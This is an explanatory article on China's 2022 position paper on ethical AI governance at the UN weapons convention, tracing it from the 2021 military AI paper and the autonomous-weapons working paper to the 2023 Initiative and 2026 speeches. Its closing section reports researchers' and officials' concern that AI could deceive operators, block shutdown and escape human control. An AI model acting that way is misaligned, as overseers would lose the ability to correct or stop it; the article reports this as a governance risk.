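# China's 2022 position paper on strengthening ethical governance of AI

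## The weapons convention and China's 2021 paper on military AI

China's *Position Paper on Strengthening Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) briefly sets out how governments should regulate, develop, use and cooperate on AI, and calls for AI to always stay under human control. Xinhua (2022), the Chinese state news agency, reported that Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted it in Geneva on 16 November 2022. He did so at the yearly meeting of the parties to a UN weapons treaty, an unusual venue for a paper that deals with privacy, data quality and public education. The paper followed a decade of talks on autonomous weapons and two earlier papers that China wrote for the same forum.

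### A treaty that runs on consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1981 and covers weapons that injure excessively or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its bans and limits are in five protocols, which deal with undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, according to Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, a Tsinghua University report on the politics of "human control". China belongs to the convention and all five protocols, as its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW parties notes. The 1995 laser protocol matters most here because it banned a weapon pre-emptively and China has held it up as a model for autonomous weapons.

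Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) can select and attack targets without a person intervening. The *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), dates the debate to 2013, when a report by the UN investigator Christof Heyns led the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to take up the subject. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party, has led the discussions since 2017. Delegates worry about whether a machine can tell a civilian from a combatant, who is responsible for an unlawful killing, and whether anyone should let an algorithm choose whom to kill. They disagree most about the remedy. Some states hold that existing international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, is enough, while others want a new treaty.

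Because the parties decide by consensus, a single objecting state can block a text. Boulanin describes how this affected the talks in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the 2023 yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. In 2021 the GGE met for 20 days to prepare for the Sixth Review Conference, one of the treaty's five-yearly reviews. It adopted no substantive report, largely because Russia, with India and Cuba, opposed most of the draft. The conference, held that December, mostly renewed the group's old mandate. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, delegates were still arguing two days into a five-day session about whether and how to hold it. Human Rights Watch (2022) noted that proposals for a binding instrument failed despite majority support.

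A government can submit a position paper to such a forum without anyone's agreement, and the paper binds nobody, including that government. But it does give the chair wording that sometimes ends up in later texts. States submitted ten written proposals to the GGE in 2022, and the chair built a draft from what the proposals had in common. Boulanin found that most states could by then accept a "two-tiered approach", which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. But delegates cut most of the draft's substance before adopting it, and could agree only that work on the proposals should "intensify" in 2023.

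### The 2021 paper

Li Song presented the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) on 13 December 2021, the opening day of the Sixth Review Conference. According to Xinhua, Li called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. It covers military AI in general, LAWS being only one case, and China arranged its requests under eight headings:

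| Heading | What China asks of countries |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic security | Develop military AI prudently; do not seek absolute military advantage |
| Military policies | Never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony |
| Law and ethics | Put people's well-being first, follow the principle of "AI for good", comply with humanitarian law and with national or regional ethical norms |
| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control; try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time; restrict the military use of AI data |
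| Research and development | Show self-restraint; hold humans finally responsible; train operators |
| Risk management and control | Apply stricter rules to riskier systems; avoid premature use of dangerous technologies; limit proliferation |
| Rules-making | Talk with all sides and work towards a universal international regime |
| International cooperation | Help developing countries govern AI; oppose ideological lines and "man-made barriers" in technology |

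The 2021 paper's firmest statements appear under technological security and research and development, and they vary in strength. The paper says flatly that "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control", but it says only that countries must make "efforts" to ensure that people can halt a weapon at any time. Countries also "need to adhere" to the principle that a human is the final responsible party, so a commander could not blame the machine. The GGE had already agreed on that principle in 2019. China did not say which weapons are "relevant" or how much control is enough, and it did not name any weapon to be prohibited.

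The phrase "human control" did place China on one side of an ongoing dispute. Bruun, who wrote the chapter of the same title in SIPRI's previous yearbook, reports that most GGE delegations in 2021 wanted "human control" as the standard, and that Canada, Israel and the United States were among those who kept it out of the agreed language. The United States preferred "human judgement". Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, cite China's 2021 paper as support for a global agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that people cannot suspend. The paper includes a duty to try to ensure suspension and a general call for an international regime, but it does not call for that agreement.

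Outside reactions ranged from neutral to scornful. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American defence research organisation CNA, summarised the paper without comment. The same issue summarised an article from the Chinese military's newspaper, whose author expected machines gradually to take the lead in carrying out operations while humans kept planning, final decisions and top-level control. The two positions are compatible because "human control" leaves room for machines to take that role.

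*China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), a commentary on the technology site The Next Web, called the paper "gibberish" and found no mention in it of restricting machines that choose and fire on targets. This is partly right, because the paper contains no ban, and a position paper could not have prevented China from building autonomous weapons anyway. But the article overlooks the paper's demand that weapons be under human control, which does restrict autonomy, if only loosely.

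Megha Pardhi, an analyst at India's Takshashila Institution, argued in Asia Times that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power and used words such as "ethics", "openness" and "multilateralism" to do so. Others repeated this reading. Pardhi also suspected that China feared falling behind in military AI, and doubted that the proposals could work, because a face-recognition system used at a checkpoint can also identify a leader to kill.

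A fair amount of evidence supports the view that the paper was about China's image. Bode and colleagues found no public Chinese law against developing autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, Chinese firms were exhibiting loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) that could reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. China also gave up nothing by issuing the paper, for the reasons already given.

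Concern for its image does not fully explain why China chose these demands. Bode and colleagues think China's main motive is that a ban would help hold back a technologically stronger United States. Li Song's presentation fits this. "Countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint", Li said, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The Chinese leadership also has a domestic reason to want control. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noted that China's military prizes centralised command and hesitates to give even its human officers much latitude, "let alone machines". Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, mapped official, military and academic writing and found that Chinese authors do debate the ethics of military AI.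 That debate centres on control by the Communist Party and is deliberately ambiguous where national security is at stake. The demand for human control is therefore probably sincere, but within limits that became clearer the next summer.

### Five features, all at once

In July 2022 China circulated a second paper, this time on LAWS alone, which the UN issued formally on 9 August. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) follows the two-tiered pattern: countries should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has these basic characteristics:

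1. Lethality: it carries a sufficient lethal payload.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

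China proposed a ban, modelled on the blinding-laser protocol, for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Because a weapon must have all five to be banned, each added characteristic narrows the ban. If any one had been enough, the ban would have covered a great many systems, including every weapon with a lethal payload.

The proposed ban would not cover a drone that patrols an area and attacks armoured vehicles without human approval, as long as its operator had an abort button. The drone is lethal, and if the operator never presses the button, no human plays any part in the attack. But the operator could have stopped it, so it lacks the third feature. It would fall outside the ban even if it could not tell military from civilian vehicles and rewrote its own software in flight. Kania saw in 2018, when China first listed the same five features, then as a definition of LAWS, that a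 weapon with a shutdown failsafe would not count. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), calls the resulting line "remarkably narrow".

The fourth feature, being indiscriminate, narrows China's ban further. According to UNODA, the Sixth Review Conference had already affirmed that nobody may use inherently indiscriminate lethal autonomous weapons. Any weapon with all five features is indiscriminate by definition, so the ban would cover only weapons whose use is already illegal. A new instrument could still add to existing law, for instance by stopping countries from building or selling these weapons.

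The working paper comes closer to defining human control than the 2021 paper did. In it, acceptable weapons "could have a high degree of autonomy" but are always under human control, which means that people can use them securely and reliably and suspend them at any time, and that they comply with humanitarian law. A drone with an abort button would still fail the legal test if it confused tanks with buses. A more accurate one could be acceptable, because none of these conditions requires a person to approve each target. Military writers call this arrangement a human "on the loop", who supervises, as opposed to a human "in the loop", who decides.

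The value of such supervision depends on the circumstances. Bode and colleagues point to air defence systems, whose operators often have little time to veto an attack and may not understand how the system chose its target. In such a case, an abort button satisfies the wording but may do little to protect the people below.

The two categories also leave a gap. A weapon that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians but cannot be recalled after launch fits neither. It is not unacceptable, because it does not kill indiscriminately, and it is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. China gave no rule for such a weapon. Finland, France, Germany and four other European states made a different proposal in 2022, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks, presented alongside China's. They would outlaw lethal weapons that operate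 completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, whether or not the weapons kill indiscriminately or learn.

China gave several reasons for keeping the ban narrow. It said that the technologies behind LAWS have civilian uses, so a wider discussion would bring in more objections and make any outcome harder to reach. It also said that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. Finally, it argued that a weapon can be autonomous at some links of the "killing chain", from observation to action, without striking indiscriminately, so general prohibitions "may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries" and their right to peaceful technology. The first reason has some force because a single state can block any decision in the CCW. The last is weaker. It supports exempting reconnaissance drones, China's own example, but does not explain why a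 weapon that selects and kills by itself should also have to be unstoppable, indiscriminate and self-improving before it is banned. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) traces China's ambivalence to competing interests among the country's economic, scientific, military and diplomatic actors.

For everything outside the ban, China proposed tiered regulation, with each country deciding on its own measures.

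### Ethical norms as a priority

Paragraph 15, the last in the working paper, foreshadows the November position paper. China wrote that because the technology was moving quickly, the international community "could consider formulating ethical norms as a priority". These norms should put people's well-being at the centre and follow the principle of AI for good, both phrases from the law-and-ethics heading of the 2021 paper. They would also guide countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms" in building and using weapons, which leaves much of the content to each country.

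China had already required "ethics first" in a March 2022 policy document on the ethics of science and technology, which Zhu and Chen mention in *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*, a Tsinghua University commentary. Zhu and colleagues later recommended putting ethics first for autonomous weapons too. They expected that strict human control would be hard to impose through any new protocol, and noted that NATO, the United States and China were all turning to softer ethical rules in the meantime.

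Focusing on ethical norms had practical advantages for China, because states can discuss them without first agreeing on a definition of LAWS, and such norms do not restrict weapons programmes. The GGE's July session then ended without substantive conclusions, and Li Song submitted the ethics paper at the next formal occasion, the November meeting of the parties. The paper recalled China's 2021 call to observe ethical norms for AI and presented its new proposals as a continuation of that call.

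## What the 2022 paper asks governments to do

China's ethics paper is UN document CCW/MSP/2022/WP.1. Accounts of the paper give two dates because Li Song submitted it on 16 November and China presented it to a UN meeting the next day, under an agenda item for emerging issues, as the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2022) records. Only Austria, Cuba and Pakistan also spoke on that item. The meeting's conclusions do not mention the paper, and they address AI only by extending the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for another ten days in 2023.

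Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning commented on the paper on 17 November. Wang (2022), in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*, reported in the state-run China Daily that she warned of serious ethical problems if people abuse AI. She also mentioned the Global Development Initiative and the Global Security Initiative, two of President Xi Jinping's diplomatic programmes, as ways to address the challenges. The Global Times' *China calls for strengthening AI ethical governance at Convention on Certain Conventional* (2022) quoted her as promising that China would promote governance plans "with a broad consensus". The ministry's arms control department still lists the paper among its positions on its page *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, where it is the oldest of seven entries.

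China's paper is not a law. No legislature passed it, and it creates no offence, regulator or penalty. AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws and policies, marks it "Enacted 2022-11-17", which could mislead readers into thinking it is a statute. AGORA has roughly the opposite error for the Chinese government's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a domestic text that took effect on publication but is listed as "not yet enacted".

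### The four headings

The paper opens by warning that misuse of AI could undermine human dignity, worsen discrimination, disrupt legal systems and affect national defence, according to the summary in China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022). That headline wrongly presents the paper as being about military AI. The introduction mentions defence, but none of the demands under the four headings mentions weapons, soldiers or war.

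Under the regulation heading, China asks governments to give priority to ethics, write rules and guidelines for AI, and define the responsibilities and powers of the organisations involved. It also asks them to set up ethics review, in which a committee checks a research project for ethical risk before it starts, and an early warning system for new risks. Two further recommendations are "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules quickly as the technology changes, and "tiered and categorized management", which means stricter rules for riskier kinds of AI. China does not say what the tiers are or which systems belong in them. Each government is to build an ethical system suited to its own "national conditions", so two governments could follow this advice and end up with very different rules.

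On research and development, the position paper states that governments "should require R&D entities" to build ethics into the whole research process, avoid using dangerous technologies too early, and keep AI under human control. Developers would also have to make their algorithms more transparent, explainable and reliable, obey data rules, improve the quality of their data, and put data collection and algorithm development through ethics review to avoid bias.

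Under the utilisation heading, the paper asks governments to ban uses of AI that "run counter to laws, regulations, ethics and standards", its only outright prohibition. Much of this is circular, since a use that breaks the law is already illegal. The word "ethics" could widen the ban, but only after someone decides whose ethics apply. The other demands are more practical. The paper asks governments to have AI products evaluated before use and monitored afterwards, make ethics training routine, and arrange emergency mechanisms and compensation. It also asks them to protect personal data, make it easier for people to withdraw consent to its use, educate the public about AI, and guarantee the public's right to know about AI and participate meaningfully in decisions.

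China wants countries to share the benefits of AI and write the rules on AI ethics together. Its most specific demand is that joint research projects meet the ethics requirements and pass review in every country whose researchers take part. If Chinese and Brazilian scientists built a medical system together, the stricter country's rules would in effect govern the project. China also calls for an "international agreement" on AI ethics while asking for full respect for each country's own principles and practices, which is possible only if the agreement stays general.

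### Who has to do what

"Governments" is the subject of 14 of the 17 sentences under the paper's four headings. The other three are a sentence about staff who work with AI, one about joint research projects, and China's closing appeal to the international community. Addressing governments is normal for a diplomatic text, because they are the parties to the convention. None of the demands is addressed to companies, so a company would have to follow one only if its own government had made it a rule. For the paper to affect any AI system, a government must first choose to act on it, although it is not binding, and then get developers to comply.

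The paper mentions human control once, at the end of the first sentence on research and development, directly after the call to avoid "premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences". The two demands fit together, since a developer who cannot yet control a system has a good reason not to release it. Under this heading, the demand for human control applies to developers, who can build a stop button. China does not repeat it under utilisation, where it would apply to the people who decide whether to press the button. The word "always" suggests that China meant control to last after release, but the paper does not explain who would then exercise it.

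In the preamble, China describes itself as "advocating" the two slogans its diplomats use most often on this subject, "people-centred" and "AI for good". Neither phrase appears again under the four headings, and neither creates a duty of its own. Because the paper gives no criteria for identifying a people-centred policy, a government that wanted to show it was following the paper would have to point to its review committees or its privacy rules.

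China describes accountability in more detail than any other idea in the paper, although it spreads the description across three headings. Under its proposals, governments write the rules and define who is responsible for what. Committees review projects, and developers make their systems traceable so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened. If something goes wrong, an emergency mechanism limits the damage and a compensation scheme pays the people harmed. The sequence is sensible, but China does not say who funds the compensation, what penalty a negligent developer faces, or how an injured person brings a complaint.

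### A hiring tool as a test

Suppose a software company builds a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. It trains the program on a retailer's past hiring decisions, and the retailer then uses it on CVs and short video interviews. An inspector who wanted to hold the two companies to the paper's first three headings would get this far:

| Demand | What it means for the hiring tool | Can the inspector check it? |
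| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiered management | The government decides how risky hiring tools are | Only after the government publishes its tiers |
| Ethics review | A committee examines the training data and the ranking method | Yes, the committee's decision is on file or it is not |
| Data quality | The old hiring records are complete and accurate | Partly; the inspector can count errors, but has no acceptable error rate |
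| Explainability | The company can explain a low ranking | No; the paper does not say to whom or in how much detail |
| Fairness | The program does not discriminate | No; there is no measure of discrimination |
| Human control | People stay in charge of the program | No; there is no minimum role for the recruiter |
| Evaluation and training | The retailer tests the program first and trains its recruiters | Yes, from test reports and training records |
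| Withdrawing permission | An applicant can stop the retailer from using the video | Yes, by making a request |
| Compensation | Wrongly rejected applicants can claim | Partly; a scheme exists or not, but nobody knows what it should pay |

The inspector can mostly check whether a procedure exists, but judging its results is harder. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the program passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women to a recruiter, the women's pass rate is two thirds of the men's. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a rate below four fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign, and this program falls below that threshold. China's paper sets no such threshold. The software company could reply that more of the men had warehouse experience, and the inspector could not tell from the paper whether that justifies the gap.

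Human control is no easier to judge. The recruiter reads the 500 applications that got through and chooses whom to hire, but nobody has read the other 1,500. Inspectors could disagree about whether this counts as human control, depending on how strictly they read the same sentence in the paper.

Numerical thresholds belong in national laws and technical standards, which China asks governments to write, so it would be unfair to expect them in a short paper for diplomats. But the example shows how much work China left to governments, and that a government could do that work badly while still following the text.

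### Where the wording came from

China presented its proposals as based on "its own policies and practices" and on useful international experience. The domestic part is easy to trace. Most of the demands under the first three headings come from two Chinese documents. One is the 2021 Ethical Norms, which a government expert committee on AI issued that September. The other is the Chinese government's *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance* (2022), the March policy document that had already put "ethics first". Some passages are almost identical, even in separate English translations:

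| Domestic text | November 2022 paper |
| --- | --- |
| Norms, article 11: "completeness, timeliness, consistency, normativeness and accuracy of data" | "completeness, timeliness, consistency, normalization and accuracy of data" |
| Norms, article 13: "fully consider the diversity of demands, avoid potential data and algorithmic bias" | "fully consider diversified demands, avoid potential data and algorithms bias" |
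| Opinion, on joint research: "comply with the requirements of management for ethics in science and technology" | "comply with the requirements of AI ethics management" |

The emergency mechanisms and compensation come from article 17 of the Norms, and the request for ethical systems that suit national conditions comes from the Opinion. Within a week of the position paper's publication, Zeng (2022), a member of the committee that issued the Norms, described both documents in *China responsible on AI ethical governance* as part of the Chinese experience from which the position paper "gets inspiration".

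The domestic texts also help explain some of the paper's odd English. China asks governments to "require" developers to "voluntarily" incorporate ethics, which sounds contradictory. The corresponding article in the Chinese original of the Norms uses 主动, which means "on one's own initiative", and "voluntarily" in the 2022 paper is probably a translation of the same word. "Bear in mind worst-case scenarios" seems to be a version of "bottom-line thinking", a stock phrase of Chinese officials that appears in both domestic documents.

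The Norms apply directly to companies, organisations and individuals. In the 2022 paper, the version it took to Geneva, China instead asks governments to make demands of these groups. According to a note in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by the Georgetown research centre CSET, the Norms specify neither enforcement nor punishment. Under the Chinese government's Opinion, however, authorities can stop a project, recover its funding, revoke awards and bar researchers from state-funded work. China left all these penalties out of the international version.

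The 2022 paper also left out several protections for individuals. Under the Chinese government's Norms, companies should tell users that a product contains AI and offer them a simple way to opt out. This would have helped the applicants for the warehouse jobs. Under the 2022 paper, they have only the public's general right to know and the right to withdraw their data.

### What changed since the 2021 paper

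Much of the rest came from China's December 2021 paper on military AI. China repeated that paper's warning against premature use word for word, and kept its calls for tiered regulation, staff training and accountability mechanisms. It extended all of these from military AI to AI in general, and added subjects with little or no relevance to a paper about weapons, such as bias, privacy, consumer compensation and public education.

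The 2022 paper's demand for human control is broader but weaker than the 2021 one. In 2021 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that relevant weapon systems "must" be under human control. The 2022 paper extends the demand to all AI at all times, but says that governments "should require" this of developers. It also gives less weight to people-centred policy and AI for good, which were among the things countries "need to" do in 2021 and now appear in the preamble.

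The 2022 paper leaves out two of the firmest ideas in the 2021 paper, that people should be able to suspend a system at any time and that a human is ultimately responsible for what it does. China already had wording for both in article 3 of the Norms, from which the 2022 paper borrows heavily. Only four months earlier, its working paper on LAWS had also treated the ability to suspend a system as part of what human control means.

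China has not explained the omissions. The drafters may have thought that "always under the control of humans" already covers suspension, as it did in the working paper. They may also have wanted to avoid a rule that makes sense for a drone but is awkward for civilian systems, since switching off a hospital's monitoring software or a power grid's controls could hurt people. The omission of final human responsibility is harder to explain this way, because that principle would have suited the hiring tool and stopped the retailer from blaming the program. Without it, the paper asks governments to define responsibilities but does not rule out any way of assigning them.

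Zeng's commentary went beyond the 2022 paper's text in saying that AI should remain under "meaningful human control", a term that many campaigners against autonomous weapons use for a stricter standard. The paper uses "meaningful" only to describe public participation. One English translation of the Norms includes the full phrase, but the Chinese has no equivalent of "meaningful", and CSET translated the same passage as "always under human control".

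The 2022 paper also drops the earlier paper's demands specific to war, including compliance with humanitarian law, limits on proliferation and restraint by major powers. Even so, China told the parties to the weapons convention in November 2025 that both papers contained its proposals for regulating military AI. That is defensible, since the 2022 paper's general demands apply to all AI, including weapons.

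### "Exclusive groups" and "malicious obstruction"

The paper's sharpest language is in its section on international cooperation, where China asks governments to oppose "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological progress. China named no country, but the likely target is the United States. On 7 October 2022, 40 days before China submitted the paper, the US restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls also covered many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants produce advanced chips. The US government said China was using such chips to modernise its military and commit human rights abuses.

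The link to the export controls is an inference, and timing alone does not prove it, because China made similar complaints before the controls. In *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言*, a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, Li (2020) condemned "tech decoupling" and a "tech cold war" as bullying. The 2021 paper opposed "man-made barriers" and an overstretched idea of national security. Four days after the new controls, in *Statement at the General Debate by H.E. Amb. LI Song*, Li (2022) told a UN committee that the "Cold War mentality" was still the biggest threat to world peace. China would therefore probably have included some clause of this kind anyway. But the accusation of malice is new in November 2022, and the export controls are the most plausible reason for it.

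The October controls explain "exclusive groups" less well, since the United States had imposed them alone. The phrase fits bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 members founded in 2020 without China. Zeng explained the phrase by saying that no "rich or ideological group or club" should monopolise AI.

China objects to export controls that one country or a few countries design against another, but not to all export controls. In the 2020 speech, Li proposed a system of controls, open to all countries and free of discrimination, to keep dangerous technology away from terrorists. The clause does little to settle the dispute over targeted controls, because the United States can answer that protecting its security is not malicious.

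## The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and what came after

On 18 October 2023, eleven months after Li Song submitted the ethics paper, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), which repeats much of the paper's wording. He announced it in Beijing at the opening of the Third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The text, available online as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a short introduction and eleven proposals.

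Like the 2022 paper, the Initiative is not binding. But because Xi announced it himself, Chinese ministries and diplomats have to promote it and cannot easily depart from it. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* that Xi's role and the prominent venue were signs of the text's policy significance. It called the Initiative the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on international AI governance.

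Two weeks after the Initiative's announcement, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, cited it at the British government's AI safety summit and repeated its call for human control. China signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. In his 2026 speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi listed what China had done for global AI governance "since I proposed" the Initiative. He did not mention the 2022 paper, which predates it.

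### What China kept

| Subject | 2022 paper | 2023 Initiative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibilities | "clarify responsibilities and power boundaries of AI-related entities" | "clarify responsibilities and power boundaries for entities related to AI" |
| Ethical concerns | "respond to relevant ethical concerns at home and abroad in a timely manner" | "address domestic and international ethical concerns in a timely manner" |
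| Ethics review | "review and regulation mechanisms for ethics in science and technology" | "sci-tech ethical review and regulatory system" |
| Tiered management | "agile governance and tiered and categorized management" | "agile governance, and carry out tiered and category-based management" |
| Human control | "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans" | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
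| Exclusive groups | "oppose the building of exclusive groups" | "oppose drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" |

Most of these differences are small enough to have come from translation. One of the eleven proposals, which begins "We should put ethics first", nearly summarizes the text under the 2022 paper's regulation heading, covering most of the same points in the same order. The drafters may have worked from the 2022 paper or from the domestic documents behind it. Either way, by 2023 China had a stock of standard sentences on AI ethics.

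The sentence on human control changed in one respect. In 2022 China wrote that governments "should require R&D entities" to keep AI under control. In 2023 it wrote that "R&D entities should" do so. Addressing developers directly fits the introduction, which welcomes companies, research institutes and individuals into AI governance. But the new wording omits governments, the only party in the 2022 sentence that could have enforced the demand.

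The Initiative also omits the warning against premature use that came just before the sentence on human control in 2022. It lists human control with explainability, predictability and accurate data, so a reader could easily take human control for one more quality of a well-made product.

The Global AI Governance Initiative made China's complaint about other countries' technology policies more specific. It dropped the word "malicious" and objected to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the global AI supply chain. "Unilateral" fits the American chip controls better than the 2022 paper's phrase "exclusive groups" did.

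### What China added and dropped

The largest addition concerns sovereignty. Under the Initiative, countries that provide AI products and services to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, "social systems and social order". Generative AI probably explains some of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after China submitted the 2022 paper, and cheap, fluent propaganda soon became a common worry.

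The sovereignty clause protects governments more clearly than it protects citizens. A Chinese company selling a chatbot in Brazil would have to follow Brazilian privacy law, which helps Brazilian users, but an American company offering one in China would have to follow Chinese censorship rules. Because "social order" is so broad, a government could also invoke the clause against a foreign chatbot that gave its citizens an accurate but unwelcome account of a protest.

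China also called for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised criminals. Concordia AI thought this might mean China was interested in sharing information about terrorist uses. In other new passages, China called for open-source AI, the use of AI against climate change, and technologies that help govern AI.

The Belt and Road audience had most to gain from the last of the eleven proposals. In it, China called for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice in AI governance, and for richer countries to help them close the gap in AI capacity. It also supported "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", but did not say what powers the institution should have. This went further than China's position in 2022, when it asked only for an international agreement and a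 common framework, with no organisation to oversee them.

The Initiative keeps the 2022 position paper's coverage of risk tiers, ethics review, data accuracy, explainability, discrimination and human control, and adds a testing system based on risk levels. It drops the demands on compensation, staff training, withdrawing permission to use personal data, and the public's right to know. An inspector could have checked several of these, whereas most of the remaining demands depend on judgement.

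China meanwhile made ethics review much more concrete at home through a trial procedure that its science ministry and nine other departments finalised in October 2023 and that took effect that December. According to Concordia AI, institutions that do AI research in ethically sensitive fields must set up a review committee of at least seven members. The authorities must also arrange an independent expert review before development begins on some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health. This requirement comes closer to a working rule on human control than anything in the 2022 paper or the Initiative, but Concordia AI pointed out that its importance depends on how strictly the authorities enforce it.

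The Initiative has only one sentence on military AI, which was the whole subject of the 2021 paper. It asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using AI in the military field. China did not repeat that weapons must be under human control, that people should be able to suspend them, or that a human is ultimately responsible. The Initiative's general sentence on human control applies in principle to weapons laboratories, because they are R&D entities, but no more strictly than to makers of hiring tools.

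### The 2025 Action Plan

On 26 July 2025 the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai with strong government backing, published a longer text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Its thirteen points are mainly about development, covering data centres, clean power, open-source software, shared data sets and AI in public services. One point deals with safety and proposes risk assessments, emergency response, sharing information about threats, and ways to trace misuse of AI services. It also mentions tiered management, but only as something to "explore".

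The Action Plan does not mention military AI or use the phrase "human control". The nearest term is "controllability", which the plan lists alongside safety, reliability and fairness but does not define. At the opening of the same conference, Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, argued that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). The plan's omission therefore does not show that China had given up its demand for human control.

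The plan has weaker standing than the Initiative because it came out in the conference's name, not the central government's. Concordia AI also noted that no government body had publicly taken charge of carrying it out. But the plan is more specific than the Initiative about the United Nations, backing an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

Li also proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. A year later, Xi announced that it had been founded in Shanghai as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's collection of specialists' comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. She doubted that it would gain real traction until a broader range of countries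 joined.

### From human control to loss of control

When China's diplomats wrote about human control in 2021, they meant control of weapons that an operator could supervise and stop. Researchers who worry about "loss of control" are instead concerned about an AI system that pursues its own course and that its developers can no longer correct or shut down. An abort button is of little use if the system can deceive the operator or prevent them from pressing it.

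Prominent Chinese scientists were making this connection by the time Xi announced the Initiative. In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, convened a meeting in England with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading Western AI researchers. In their statement, the participants warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" and recommended that governments agree on red lines and shut down systems that cross them.

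By 2025, people with access to China's leadership shared the concern that humans could lose control of AI. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, spoke at the Shanghai conference in July. He said that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also expected that rushing to deploy AI would weaken human oversight. China's diplomats had touched on a similar danger in 2022, when they listed "evolution" among the features of unacceptable lethal autonomous weapons systems, but Zheng was talking about AI in general.

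Xi took up human control of AI in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he attended the conference in person for the first time. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The 2022 paper had included early warning and emergency mechanisms but the Initiative had not, so on this point Xi's speech is closer to the older text. The speech also puts the task back on states, which can pass laws and set up monitoring, whereas the Initiative had left human control to developers.

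Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, wrote in the DigiChina collection that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised it at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. She explained that the usual Chinese term, 可控 ("controllable"), can refer in official documents to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The word Xi used in July, 失控 ("loss of control"), is harder to read in those ways, and she thought it probably meant AI systems going wrong.

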